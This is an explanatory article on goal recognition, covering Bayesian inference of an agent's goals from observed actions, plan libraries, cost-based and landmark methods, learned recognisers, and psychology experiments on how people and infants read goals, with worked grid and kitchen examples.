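# Inferring the Goals of People and AI Agents from Their Behaviour

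## What goal recognition is

Goal recognition is the task of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The agent can be a person, a robot or a computer program. Researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence have worked on the problem since the 1970s, for uses such as tutoring software, help systems and tracking enemy ships. The problem now also arises with AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In this case, the record is a log of what the program did.

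Suppose someone in a kitchen fetches a kettle, then a cup, then a tin from the shelf. Most observers would conclude that the person is making tea, even though they haven't seen any tea yet. This conclusion depends on background knowledge (kettles boil water, and this household keeps its tea in a tin and its coffee in a jar), a short mental list of things people do in kitchens, and the assumption that the person isn't picking up objects at random. If the household keeps its coffee in the tin, coffee is the better guess. If the person puts all three objects in a cardboard box, they are probably packing for a move. If the person is two years old, they may be picking up objects at random, so observers can infer very little about their goal.

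### The formal problem

*A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues, 2024) defines a goal recognition problem by four inputs: a model of the environment, an initial state, a set of candidate goals, and a sequence of observations. The observations form a trace, an ordered record of what the agent did, often with gaps. The output is either a ranking of the candidate goals or a probability for each one. The technical literature calls the observer the "recogniser" and the observed agent the "subject" or "actor".

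A state describes the situation in whatever detail the model needs, such as "kettle empty, cup on the shelf". An action moves the world from one state to another, either with certainty or with some probability. If actions always work, the agent can follow a plan, which is a list of actions leading to the goal. If the kettle sometimes fails to switch on, a fixed list is no longer enough and the agent needs a policy. The conference tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)* (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026) describes a policy as a mapping from states to actions. A more general policy gives each action a probability in each state. For example, when the kettle is empty, the agent might fill it with probability 0.9 and look for biscuits with probability 0.1.

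A model can represent what the agent wants as a goal state, with a cost for each action, or as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. If the person in the kitchen gets 10 points for having tea and loses 1 for each trip across the room, tea that takes three trips is worth 7 points. Geffner (2011), in *Planning and Plan Recognition*, points out that a model with rewards doesn't need separate goals. The best policy is then the one that collects the most reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

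To get from a trace to a probability for each goal, most methods use Bayes' rule. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), write it as

P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

where G is a candidate goal and O is the trace. P(G) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer looks at the trace. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would produce that trace. The constant α only makes the answers add up to 1. The result, P(G | O), is the posterior.

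Here is the kitchen again, with invented numbers. The observer has already seen the kettle and the cup, and has three candidate goals.

| Candidate goal | Before the tin | Chance of fetching the tin next | After the tin | Chance of boxing the tin next | After the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 50% | 80% | 83% | 1% | 16% |
| Make coffee | 40% | 10% | 8% | 1% | 2% |
| Pack for a move | 10% | 40% | 8% | 50% | 82% |

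For the tin, the observer multiplies 0.5 by 0.8 to get 0.40 for tea. Coffee and packing each come to 0.04. Dividing 0.40 by the total of 0.48 gives tea a probability of 83%. Seeing the person put the tin in a box is then enough to make packing the most likely goal, because people making a hot drink almost never do that.

The probabilities in the table also depend heavily on the list of candidates. Most methods, as Amado and colleagues note, assume that the list includes the true goal. If we remove packing from the list and repeat the calculation, the observer remains 91% sure of tea even after watching the tin go into the box. The probabilities still add up to 1, so the calculation gives no sign that the true goal is missing.

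### Activities, plans, goals and intent

Goal recognition is closely related to activity recognition and plan recognition. Activity recognition takes raw sensor data, such as video or motion-tracker readings, and labels each stretch of it with an activity, such as "filling the kettle" or "reaching for the shelf". This is difficult mostly because the data is noisy. Goal recognition usually starts from labels like these and infers the goal behind the actions, which is difficult because one action can serve many goals. Plan recognition infers the whole plan, including the steps already done and the steps still to come. In an example from Mirsky and colleagues, a plan recogniser observing a break-in to a computer network should identify both the intruder's goal and how far the intruder has got.

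These boundaries shift with the level of description. *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* (Van-Horenbeke and Peer, 2021) gives the example of going to the bakery, which is a goal for someone leaving the house but an action for someone who wants bread. Getting bread is itself a step towards lunch. The goal of a trace therefore depends on the level of description, and two observers can give different answers without contradicting each other. The names used in the literature can also confuse readers. The method in *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) recovers goals, despite the paper's title, and *What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021) lists this mismatch among the field's common sources of confusion.

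Mirsky and colleagues advise against the term "intent recognition": "Don't use this term. Nothing good comes from it." Philosophers use "intent" for at least two different mental states, military officers use it for what the senior officer wanted to happen, and people who build chatbots use it for the category of a user's request. We still need to distinguish intent from a goal, which, in the thin sense that the mathematics requires, is whatever the agent's actions are directed at. Intent is a goal that the agent knowingly acts towards, and it matters when someone has to decide whether an outcome was meant or was a mistake.

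An act can have a consequence that makes a further act possible, but it doesn't follow that the person performed the first act in order to be able to perform the second. If it did, the psychologist Charles Schmidt remarks in *Understanding Human Action* (1975), "our jails would be much fuller." Handing someone a quarter can be buying, repaying or helping, depending on what the giver believes and wants. On Schmidt's account, an act's useful consequence gives the observer one reason to think the agent was aiming at it, and the observer has to weigh that reason against any others. It is hard to say how far behaviour alone can settle what the agent was aiming at.

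### What the agent knows about the observer, and what the observer misses

Kinds of goal recognition differ in how the agent treats the observer. In keyhole recognition, the agent is unaware of the observer or doesn't care. In intended recognition, the agent acts so that the observer will understand. Someone making tea, for instance, might hold up the tin so that a guest can nod. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) traces both terms to a 1981 paper by Cohen, Perrault and Allen. In adversarial recognition, the agent wants to hide its goal or suggest a false one.

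Most research assumes the keyhole case, which simplifies the problem because the observer can assume that the agent's actions aren't meant to inform or mislead them. Conversation is the main example of the intended case. In *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, Blaylock (2001) retells an exchange at an information booth in a Toronto train station. A passenger asks when the Montreal train leaves, and the clerk gives both the time and the gate, presumably having inferred that the passenger wants to board the train. Very little work on the adversarial case existed when Blaylock was writing. Later researchers approached it from the agent's side, with algorithms that choose a route to keep the destination ambiguous for as long as possible.

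These labels describe what the observer believes about the agent, and the observer can be wrong. A teenager who wants the biscuits and knows a parent is listening might rattle the kettle on the way to the cupboard. A parent who assumes the keyhole case will infer that the teenager wants tea. The literature on deceptive planning calls this kind of observer "naive".

Even an honest agent's trace is often missing some actions, because the observer looked away or the log doesn't cover them. Ramírez and Geffner (2009) deal with these gaps by checking whether the observed actions appear in a plan in the same order, with any number of unseen actions in between. For example, the trace "fill kettle, fetch tin" fits the plan "fill kettle, boil water, fetch cup, fetch tin, pour", but "fetch tin, fill kettle" doesn't, because its actions are in the wrong order.

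Noise is a different problem. Masters and Vered recommend keeping the word for observations of things that never happened, as when a camera mistakes the coffee jar for the tea tin. Other researchers, including Ramírez and Geffner, have also used it for real but inefficient behaviour, like walking the long way round the table. It would be better to separate the two, because only the detour is something the person did, and a program that handles detours well may still go badly wrong on a false record. Sometimes the observer sees effects but no actions. If the kettle is hot, and kettles in this kitchen sometimes switch themselves on, the observer can't tell whether anyone heated it deliberately.

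### Plan libraries and why they gave way

*The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) is the field's founding paper. It presents BELIEVER, a computer system that was also a psychological theory of how people understand each other's actions. The group had run experiments in which people read a description of a sequence of actions and stopped at intervals to summarise what the actor was trying to do. According to Blaylock, the readers gave a single best guess even when the evidence was quite ambiguous. If they lacked details, they kept the guess vague ("John is getting something to eat"), and they replaced it when a new action contradicted it. Most later programs instead keep a long list of hypotheses and narrow it down as evidence comes in.

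*Generalized Plan Recognition* (Kautz and Allen, 1986) gave the field its first general formal theory. The theory uses a plan library, a catalogue written in advance of the plans an agent might follow and the steps in each one. In an example from Kautz's later account, the library holds four plans: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, and robbery involves getting a gun and going to a bank. If someone gets a gun and the library is complete, the person is either hunting or robbing a bank. Then the person goes to a bank. This could be a robbery or a hunting trip with a stop to cash a cheque. Kautz's rule is to choose the explanation with the fewest separate plans, which here is robbery.

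A gun and a bank are weak evidence for that conclusion. In a district full of hunters, the errand is surely more likely, but the logic cannot take the number of hunters into account. Kautz acknowledges this, and says a major strength of the probabilistic approach is that it can treat some plans as more likely than others from the start. Bayes' rule does this through the prior. Kautz also points out that the two approaches share a weakness, because a Bayesian observer assumes the list of hypotheses is complete, just as the library's author does.

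Libraries were hard to scale because they had to be complete. Kautz restricted the theory to stereotyped behaviour, where a designer can list every way of reaching a goal beforehand. Writing the list by hand was, in Blaylock's words, "a slow and painstaking process", and a designer had to start again for each new subject area. Systems of the time had mostly dealt with fewer than a hundred goals, and their running time tended to grow exponentially. Neal Lesh did generate libraries of up to 500,000 goals automatically, though many of these were combinations of simpler ones. In some domains, a complete list is impossible. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) gives the example of the blocks world, a standard toy problem about stacking blocks, which has only a few kinds of action but infinitely many possible goals and plans. An arm reaching for a cup can also take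 infinitely many paths.

In a 2009 paper, Ramírez and Geffner removed the need to store plans. Their observer has a model of what actions do and a list of candidate goals, and uses a planning algorithm to generate plans for each goal when needed. They describe plan recognition as "planning in reverse", since the observer starts with actions and looks for the goal. The designer still has to supply the goals and the model, but no longer has to foresee every plan that could achieve each goal.

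### The assumption that does the work

The four inputs don't depend on whether the observed agent is a human or a computer process, and Amado and colleagues explicitly make no distinction between the two. The observer does need the likelihood, which requires some account of how an agent with a given goal would behave. A library supplied this account by listing the plans. Without a library, the observer usually assumes that the agent is roughly rational, meaning only that it is more likely to take an efficient route to its goal than an inefficient one.

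The inference depends almost entirely on this assumption. Fetching the tin is evidence for tea because it is a step on a short route to tea and a detour on the way to coffee. An agent that chose its actions at random, like the two-year-old, would be equally likely to fetch the tin whatever its goal. The likelihoods would then cancel out of Bayes' rule, leaving the observer with the probabilities it started with.

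Goal recognition methods differ in how rational they assume the agent to be. The 2009 method assumed perfect rationality and kept only the goals for which the trace fitted an optimal plan, so one wasted step could eliminate every candidate, including the right one. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner introduced a graded score based on plan costs, which allows a goal to remain plausible even if the agent pursues it inefficiently. Masters and Vered also prefer this looser meaning of rationality, in which an agent is sensitive to cost but does not always find the optimal plan. Whether people judge each other's goals in this way is an empirical question, and in at least one experiment with a robot arm, their judgements did not simply track efficiency.

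Another difficulty is that observers normally measure cost by their own model of the world. If the agent shares that model, the observer can ask, as Masters and Vered put it, "If I were performing those actions, what would I be trying to achieve?" But when a machine watches a human, or a human watches a machine, the two may differ in what they know and what they find easy, and the observer then needs a separate model of what the agent believes. For example, a guest who doesn't know where the tea is might open four cupboards to find it, which looks like an inefficient way to make tea if the host forgets that the guest doesn't know.

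## Scoring candidate goals with a planner

A planner is a program that takes a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If each action has a cost, the planner can also calculate the cost of the lowest-cost plan. Ramírez and Geffner used these costs as evidence about goals. For each candidate goal, the observer works out how far the observed actions would have taken an agent with that goal out of its way. The bigger the detour, the worse the goal explains the actions.

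### From plan costs to probabilities

The 2009 version was a pass-or-fail test. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent restacks six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees the agent take T off A, take R off E, and later pick T up from the table. The shortest plan for each word takes 14 moves. Only "tray" can still be spelled in 14 moves if the plan must include those three in that order, so "tray" is the inferred goal.

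The 2010 paper gives an example where this test fails. An agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six destinations but wanders a little on the way, and the test rejects all six.

The 2010 method compares two costs for each goal G. One is c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the trace O. The other is c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't contain it. The difference between them is

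Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, then converts this difference into a likelihood:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ(G, O)))

If the two plans are equally good, Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. If the observed actions are a detour for that goal, Δ is positive and the likelihood falls towards 0. If avoiding those actions would have required a detour, Δ is negative and the likelihood rises towards 1. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with the prior. For the wandering agent, three wrong destinations are the most probable after three steps, and the right one is the single most probable after step 11.

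An ordinary planner has no option to require that a plan include particular actions. Ramírez and Geffner solve this by adding an extra fact to the model that becomes true only when all the observed actions have happened in order. The observer runs the planner twice for each goal, once requiring the fact to be true at the end and once requiring it to be false.

The constant β sets how much a detour lowers a goal's likelihood. A detour of 2 steps gives a likelihood of 0.12 when β is 1, 0.45 when β is 0.1, and about 0.00005 when β is 5. When β is 0, every goal gets the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), interpret a β below 1 as scepticism about whether the agent is rational by the observer's measure of cost. The right value also depends on the units. Measuring a route in feet instead of metres multiplies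 every cost by about 3.3, which has the same effect as multiplying β by 3.3.

*A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021) reports that virtually every method gives all goals the same prior probability, which may make the method easier to deceive.

The formula also approximates the likelihood of a trace by using only the lowest-cost plan that contains it. Ramírez and Geffner assume that an agent's chance of choosing a plan falls exponentially with the plan's cost, so the observer should strictly add up the probabilities of all the plans that contain the trace. If four plans for a goal tie for the lowest cost and only one of them contains the trace, the trace should have a likelihood of about a quarter, but the formula gives it a half.

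### A simpler formula for routes

Masters and Sardina studied the case where the agent is travelling across a map and the observer wants to know where it is going. They replace c(G, not O) with c(G), the cost of the cheapest route to the goal overall:

extra cost = c(G, O) − c(G)

They prove that this gives the same number as the original formula unless every optimal route to the goal passes through the observed points. If at least one optimal route avoids those points, it is also an optimal choice among the routes that avoid them, so both formulas subtract the same value.

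The simpler formula is faster because c(G) doesn't depend on the trace, so the observer can calculate it once at the start. Masters and Sardina tested both formulas on maps of connected rooms. When the observer had seen the first 80% of a somewhat inefficient route, the original formula took about 35 seconds per problem and the simpler one took about 2.5 seconds, and both gave identical probabilities.

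### Three goals on a grid

In this example, an agent moves on a five-by-five grid with no obstacles, where each move goes one cell north, south, east or west and costs 1. The agent starts in the corner at (0,0) and might be going to A at (4,0), B at (4,4) or C at (0,4). The observer initially considers all three equally likely. The agent moves two cells east, then one north. To keep the arithmetic short, the probabilities in the table are each goal's weight, exp(−extra cost), divided by the sum of the three weights. The logistic function gives slightly different numbers but the same ranking.

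| | A (4,0) | B (4,4) | C (0,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest route from the start | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| **After two moves east, at (2,0)** | | | |
| Cheapest route that includes these moves | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Extra cost | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| Posterior | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| **After one more move north, at (2,1)** | | | |
| Cheapest route that includes these moves | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Extra cost | 2 | 0 | 4 |
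| Weight | 0.135 | 1 | 0.018 |
| Posterior | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

The two moves east nearly eliminate C, because an agent going there would have walked 4 cells for nothing. They give A and B equal weights, because a shortest route to either goal can begin with those moves. Equal weights cancel out of Bayes' rule, so an observer who started out thinking A was four times as likely as B would still think so. A faster computer or a sharper camera wouldn't help. The observer has to wait until the routes separate, unless someone can redesign the space so that they separate sooner. In this example, one step north is enough to distinguish A from B, because that step would be wasted if the agent were going to A.

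The tie comes partly from the simpler formula, though. Every shortest route to A runs straight along the bottom row, so this is the one case where the two formulas disagree. Reaching A without making those two moves would take 6 steps instead of 4. The original formula therefore gives A a Δ of −2, and with β at 1 the posteriors are 0.63 for A and 0.36 for B. Ramírez and Geffner think this kind of difference is right, because A predicts the two moves better than B does.

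Neither formula adds up the routes to each goal, and doing so favours A even more. There is one optimal route to A and there are 70 to B, of which only 15 begin with two moves east. If the agent picks at random among the optimal routes to its goal, A has a probability of 0.82. Masters and Sardina make a similar point with a map on which both formulas score two goals the same, although one has 2 optimal routes and the other has 3,003.

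But people don't pick routes at random. Someone in the habit of walking all the way along one side before turning would start with the same two moves whether they were going to A or to B, so 0.50 would be the right answer. The right answer depends on how the agent chooses between routes of equal cost, which can't be determined from the costs alone.

Masters and Sardina also prove that the observer can rank the goals using only the agent's starting point and current location. For each goal, the observer takes the lowest cost of reaching it from the current location and subtracts the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. At (2,1) this gives −1 for A, −3 for B and 1 for C. Each figure is the extra cost in the table minus 3, the number of steps the agent has taken, so the order is the same. In a building with known entrances and destinations, an observer could calculate these figures in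 advance. Masters and Sardina suggest that airport security could watch only the places where a sensitive boarding gate becomes the most likely destination.

With this shortcut, the observer would still be 87% sure of B if the agent walked in circles for an hour and came back to (2,1), even though the agent no longer seems to take efficient routes. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) measure how inefficient the agent has been and lower the observer's confidence to match.

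### The price of calling a planner

Finding routes on a small grid is easy, but planning in general is hard, and recognising goals by calling a planner is no easier. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* that classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with a manageable amount of memory, but every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case.

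The observer may also have to call the planner many times. The cost-difference method needs two calls per goal. Updating the answer after every observation therefore takes 2 × goals × observations calls, or 400 for 10 goals and 20 observations. Meneguzzi and Pereira describe a later method, by Vered and Kaminka, that needs at most goals × (observations + 1) calls, or 210 in this case, and at best one call per goal.

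Ramírez and Geffner compared two planners on a block-stacking problem with 20 possible words. A planner that always finds the lowest-cost plan took between 20 and 35 minutes per problem, and the true word always ranked first or tied for first. A greedy planner, which stops at the first plan it finds, took under a minute but was less accurate. The true word was never among the top choices when the observer saw only a tenth of the actions, and was there only 73% of the time with the complete trace. The score is the difference between two plan costs, so misjudging either one can change the ranking. In a simulated computer break-in with 15 possible attacks, the same greedy planner took about 5 seconds, and the right attack was always at the top.

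For a robot moving through continuous space, the planner also has to account for the robot's physics, and scoring one observation against one goal can take many minutes. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) avoids this by planning a reasonable path to each goal beforehand. As the robot moves, the observer only measures the robot's distance from each path.

### Landmarks

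Another way to save time is to look for landmarks instead of generating plans. A fact landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal, and an action landmark is an action that every such plan must include. For example, to put block A on block B, the agent must at some point be holding A while nothing is on top of B (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019, *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*).

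The simplest score is the fraction of a goal's landmarks that the agent has already reached:

score(G, O) = landmarks of G reached in O / all landmarks of G

Suppose making tea has four landmarks: a full kettle, hot water, an open tea tin and tea in the cup. Coffee has the same first two, then an open coffee jar and coffee in the cup. When the water is hot, both goals score 2/4. Once the tea tin is open, tea scores 3/4 and coffee stays at 2/4.

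Pereira and colleagues also give a second version of the score, which weights a landmark more heavily if few other goals share it. If the two shared landmarks count half as much as the others, opening the tin gives tea a score of 2/3 and coffee 1/3, which is a clearer lead. They also use landmarks to drop weak candidates before a slower method scores the rest.

Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, but programs find many of them quickly by treating actions as if they never undo anything, so that a block stays clear even after the agent puts something on it. The observer does this once per problem. After that, it only checks lists, and the work grows with goals × landmarks × observations. With 10 goals, 15 landmarks per goal and 20 observations, that is 3,000 simple comparisons instead of 400 planner calls. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2016) reported in *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition*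 that their first landmark method was more accurate and ten times faster than the best existing methods.

Gusmão and colleagues recently used the landmark method as a baseline for evaluating language models. Across four standard planning domains, it took between 2 and 5 seconds per problem. It usually returned only one or two goals, and these included the true goal in 45% of problems when the observer saw a tenth of the actions, 69% when it saw half and 99% when it saw all of them.

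Some landmarks are useless because they are true before the person does anything. If the kettle is already full when the person walks in, "kettle full" gives both tea and coffee credit from the start. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (Wilken, Cohausz et al., 2023) tested whether counting such facts helps, and found that leaving them out improved recognition.

Meneguzzi and Pereira note that the landmark method makes no assumption about how efficient the agent is. A person who takes an hour to make tea passes the same landmarks as one who takes three minutes. But the observer also learns nothing from detours. On the five-by-five grid, an agent going to B can go round any single cell in between, so none of those cells is a landmark, and the scores for A, B and C don't change until the agent reaches one of them. Landmarks are most useful where there are bottlenecks, like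 a locked door that needs one particular key.

### Recognisers that learn

All of these methods need someone to write down what each action requires and what it changes. Since about 2018, researchers have built recognisers that learn some or all of this from data. In their survey, Amado and colleagues divide these recognisers into those that learn an approximate model of the environment and then use it much as a planner would, and those that infer goals directly from traces without building an explicit model.

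One approach uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring reward through trial and error in a simulator. GRAQL, a 2022 system, trains a separate policy for each candidate goal and picks the goal whose policy best matches the trace. It stores its policies as tables, so it works only when the number of distinct states is limited. In *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025) replace the tables with neural networks, so their system, DRACO, can handle continuous movement. They report that it matches or beats earlier methods in discrete settings, and beats them in continuous ones while using much less computing time and memory.

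Both systems have to train a new policy whenever someone adds a goal. Shamir and Mirsky (2025), in *GRAML*, give the example of a kitchen robot that recognises which recipe a person is following and has to start training again if someone adds a recipe to the book. Their own system learns to tell whether two traces lead to the same goal, and can then do this for goals it has never seen.

GRAML's training data consists of pairs of traces, each with a label of 1 if they lead to the same goal and 0 if they don't. Random gaps in the traces prepare the network for incomplete observations. The network turns each trace into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training pushes the embeddings of same-goal traces together and the others apart. The similarity between two embeddings v and w is

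similarity(v, w) = exp(−Σ |vᵢ − wᵢ|)

Suppose the new trace has the embedding (0.2, 0.9) and the example trace for lasagne has (0.3, 0.7). The differences add up to 0.3, which gives a similarity of 0.74. The example for soup has the embedding (1.2, 0.1), so the differences add up to 1.8 and the similarity is 0.17. The observer therefore picks lasagne. To add a recipe, the designer needs only one example of someone making it. If a goal has several examples, the observer averages their similarities.

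Shamir and Mirsky tested GRAML in six simulated environments, including mazes, a car park and a robot arm, and report that it adapted to new goals faster than GRAQL and DRACO while remaining accurate. But its initial training takes longer, and if no expert can supply an example trace, GRAML needs a planner or a trained policy to produce one. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the problem to observers that must adapt to new environments, such as a maze with added walls, as well as new goals.

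Other systems combine a written model with a learned one. In *Robust Neuro-Symbolic Goal and Plan Recognition* (2023), Amado, Pereira and Meneguzzi use a neural network to guess the missing states in a trace. The written model rules out guesses that no action could produce, and a planning heuristic picks the remaining guess that makes the most progress towards the goal and the next observation. If an observation doesn't fit and the program can reach a later one without it, the program skips that observation as a probable error.

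The methods differ mainly in when the observer has to do the work:

| Method | Before the trace arrives | For each new observation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost difference | Nothing | Two planner calls per goal |
| Simpler route formula | One route search per goal | One route search per goal |
| Start and current location only | All route costs, if the map is known | Look up one number per goal |
| Landmarks | Find each goal's landmarks | Check the observation against each list |
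| GRAQL and DRACO | Train a policy for every goal | Compare the trace with each policy |
| GRAML | Train once, then obtain an example for each new goal | Compute embeddings and compare them |

### Where the scores go wrong

**A wrong model.** Suppose a wall on the five-by-five grid blocks the way north from the first two cells of the bottom row, but the observer's map doesn't show it. The shortest route to C now starts with two moves east. An observer with the right map would give each goal a probability of one third at (2,0), then give B and C 0.47 each after the move north. The observer whose map lacks the wall gives C 0.01 and then 0.02, because it measures the efficiency of the agent's route on the wrong map, although the route is in fact efficient.

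Landmark methods have the same weakness, since a fact that no plan can avoid in the model may be avoidable in the real world. Meneguzzi and Pereira describe versions that allow for actions with uncertain requirements and effects, and say that these are about as accurate as methods with a complete hand-written model. According to Amado and colleagues' survey, a recogniser that uses a learned model comes with very few guarantees if the training data lacks examples of some transitions between states. Many of these systems also assume that the agents in the training data behaved rationally, so they still rely on the assumption about efficiency.

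**False observations.** Suppose the agent is on its way to A, and after it reaches (2,0) a faulty sensor places it at (0,3). The probability of A drops to about 0.001, and B and C share the rest. If the next reading correctly places the agent at (3,0), A and B are equally likely again, because the imaginary detour lengthens the route to every goal by the same amount and so cancels out. The 2009 test can't recover from the bad reading, which permanently rules out all three goals because no shortest route to any of them passes through (2,0) and then (0,3).

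Amado, Pereira and Meneguzzi tested the effect of false observations in block-stacking problems with six candidate goals. They measured precision, which is lower when a method returns several goals at once. When they replaced about 10% of the observations with false ones, the 2009 method's precision fell from 0.40 to 0.11, while the hybrid's fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. Learning didn't help in a package-delivery domain with the same amount of noise, where the hybrid scored 0.81 and a version of their system with no neural network scored 0.84.

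The hybrid needs example plans for training, and its evaluation was small, with 80 training plans and 20 test plans in each domain. The hybrid's network also has a fixed slot for every possible fact, which limits how well it generalises to problems with different objects. The landmark method needs no training, and it tolerates noise fairly well because a false observation does harm only if it matches a landmark of the wrong goal.

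Suppose the agent wants to reach (2,4), a cell in the middle of the top row that isn't on the observer's list of goals. It walks two cells east and four north, then stops. By then the observer is 98% sure that the agent is going to B. The costs don't reveal the mistake, because the whole path lies on a lowest-cost route to B and the extra cost is zero. The only clue is that the agent has stopped moving, and the formula doesn't account for time.

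The landmark score has the same problem, since some goal on the list always has the highest fraction. GRAML also returns the most similar goal, even when the match is poor. A designer could set a minimum similarity and have the program answer "none of these" below it. This would catch a trace that doesn't resemble any goal on the list, but it could still miss a trace like the walk to (2,4), which is identical to the first six steps of a trip to B.

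## Inverse planning and how people read each other's goals

People also seem to assume, before they can talk, that agents take efficient routes to their goals. They apply this assumption even to shapes on a screen.

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The others described the shapes as living things, usually people, and 19 of them told a connected story. Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people. Of these, 35 used a word like "bully" or "quarrelsome" for the large triangle, and half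 explained the plot as two men fighting over a woman.

Infants can't describe what they see, so researchers measure how long they look. An infant who has watched the same event many times loses interest, and then looks longer at something unexpected. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) summarises an experiment in which nine-month-olds watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle, and the small circle either jumped as before or went in a straight line. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. This makes sense if they had understood the jump as a way of reaching the large circle, because with the rectangle gone there was no reason to jump. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) similarly concluded in *Taking the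 intentional stance at 12 months of age* that one-year-olds can judge whether an action is a rational way to reach a goal.

The psychologist Amanda Woodward found signs that six-month-old infants read people's goals. The infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, and then Woodward swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy in the old place than when it reached for the same toy in the new place.

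### A noisy planner run backwards

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) turned this way of reading behaviour into a calculation. The observer models how an agent with a given goal would plan, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the agent's actions. The model of the world is a Markov decision problem, which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, and the effects and costs of those actions.

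For each goal G, the observer calculates the value Q(s, a, G) of taking action a in state s. This is the expected cost of taking that action and then continuing to the goal, with a minus sign in front. If each step costs 1 and an action starts a five-step route to the goal, its value is −5. The observer then assumes that the agent chooses actions with these probabilities:

P(a | s, G) = exp(β · Q(s, a, G)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b, G))

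The sum runs over every action b that the agent could take in that state. This rule is called a Boltzmann policy, after the physicist whose formula for the energy of particles has the same form. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very large, it almost always takes the best action.

To get the posterior, the observer multiplies the prior by the probability of each action in the trace:

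P(G | trace) ∝ P(G) · P(a₁ | s₁, G) · P(a₂ | s₂, G) · …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer still has to divide by the total. Ramírez and Geffner's formula also contains a β, but their formula compares the costs of whole plans, while this one scores each action separately.

The value of β can change what an observer should infer from a detour about the agent's goal. In the same five-by-five grid, an agent at (2,0) is equally likely to be going to A at (4,0) or B at (4,4). A step north is a detour if the agent is going to A, but not if it is going to B. The table gives the probability of each move, assuming that the agent would take a shortest route afterwards.

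| Next move | To A, β = 2 | To B, β = 2 | To A, β = 0.1 | To B, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| North | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| West | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

If the agent steps north, an observer who assumes a β of 2 becomes about 97% sure of B. An observer who assumes a β of 0.1 is only 53% sure, because an agent that careless could easily step north on its way to A. The second observer would need about 25 equally informative steps to become 97% sure. But a high β is risky, because a single mistake by an agent going to A will badly mislead the observer. It can also be hard to choose β by watching the agent, because a careless agent can behave just like one that doesn't much mind a longer route.

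### Testing the model in mazes

Baker and colleagues compared this kind of model with human judgements in three experiments. Participants watched a dot, which they were told was an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze, usually with three possible goals marked A, B and C. In the first experiment, 16 people rated how likely each goal was at various points along the path. In the second, another 16 saw a longer stretch of the path and rated what the alien's goal had been at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people saw an alien take one or more routes to a single marked goal, then predicted its route from a new starting point.

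The researchers tested three versions of inverse planning. In the simplest, the agent has one fixed goal. In the second, it can change goals, and in the third, it can make a stop on the way. They also tested a rule of thumb that infers the goal only from the direction of the latest move. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

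| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal can include a stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, so most of those trials couldn't show whether people were doing anything more sophisticated. The informative trials had a wall with a gap in it. Some aliens walked round the wall instead of taking the gap, which was the quick way to B. Just past the wall, their last few moves suited A and B equally well, and the rule of thumb gave the two goals similar ratings. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien going to B would have used the gap. They were taking into account a route that the alien hadn't taken, as inverse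 planning does.

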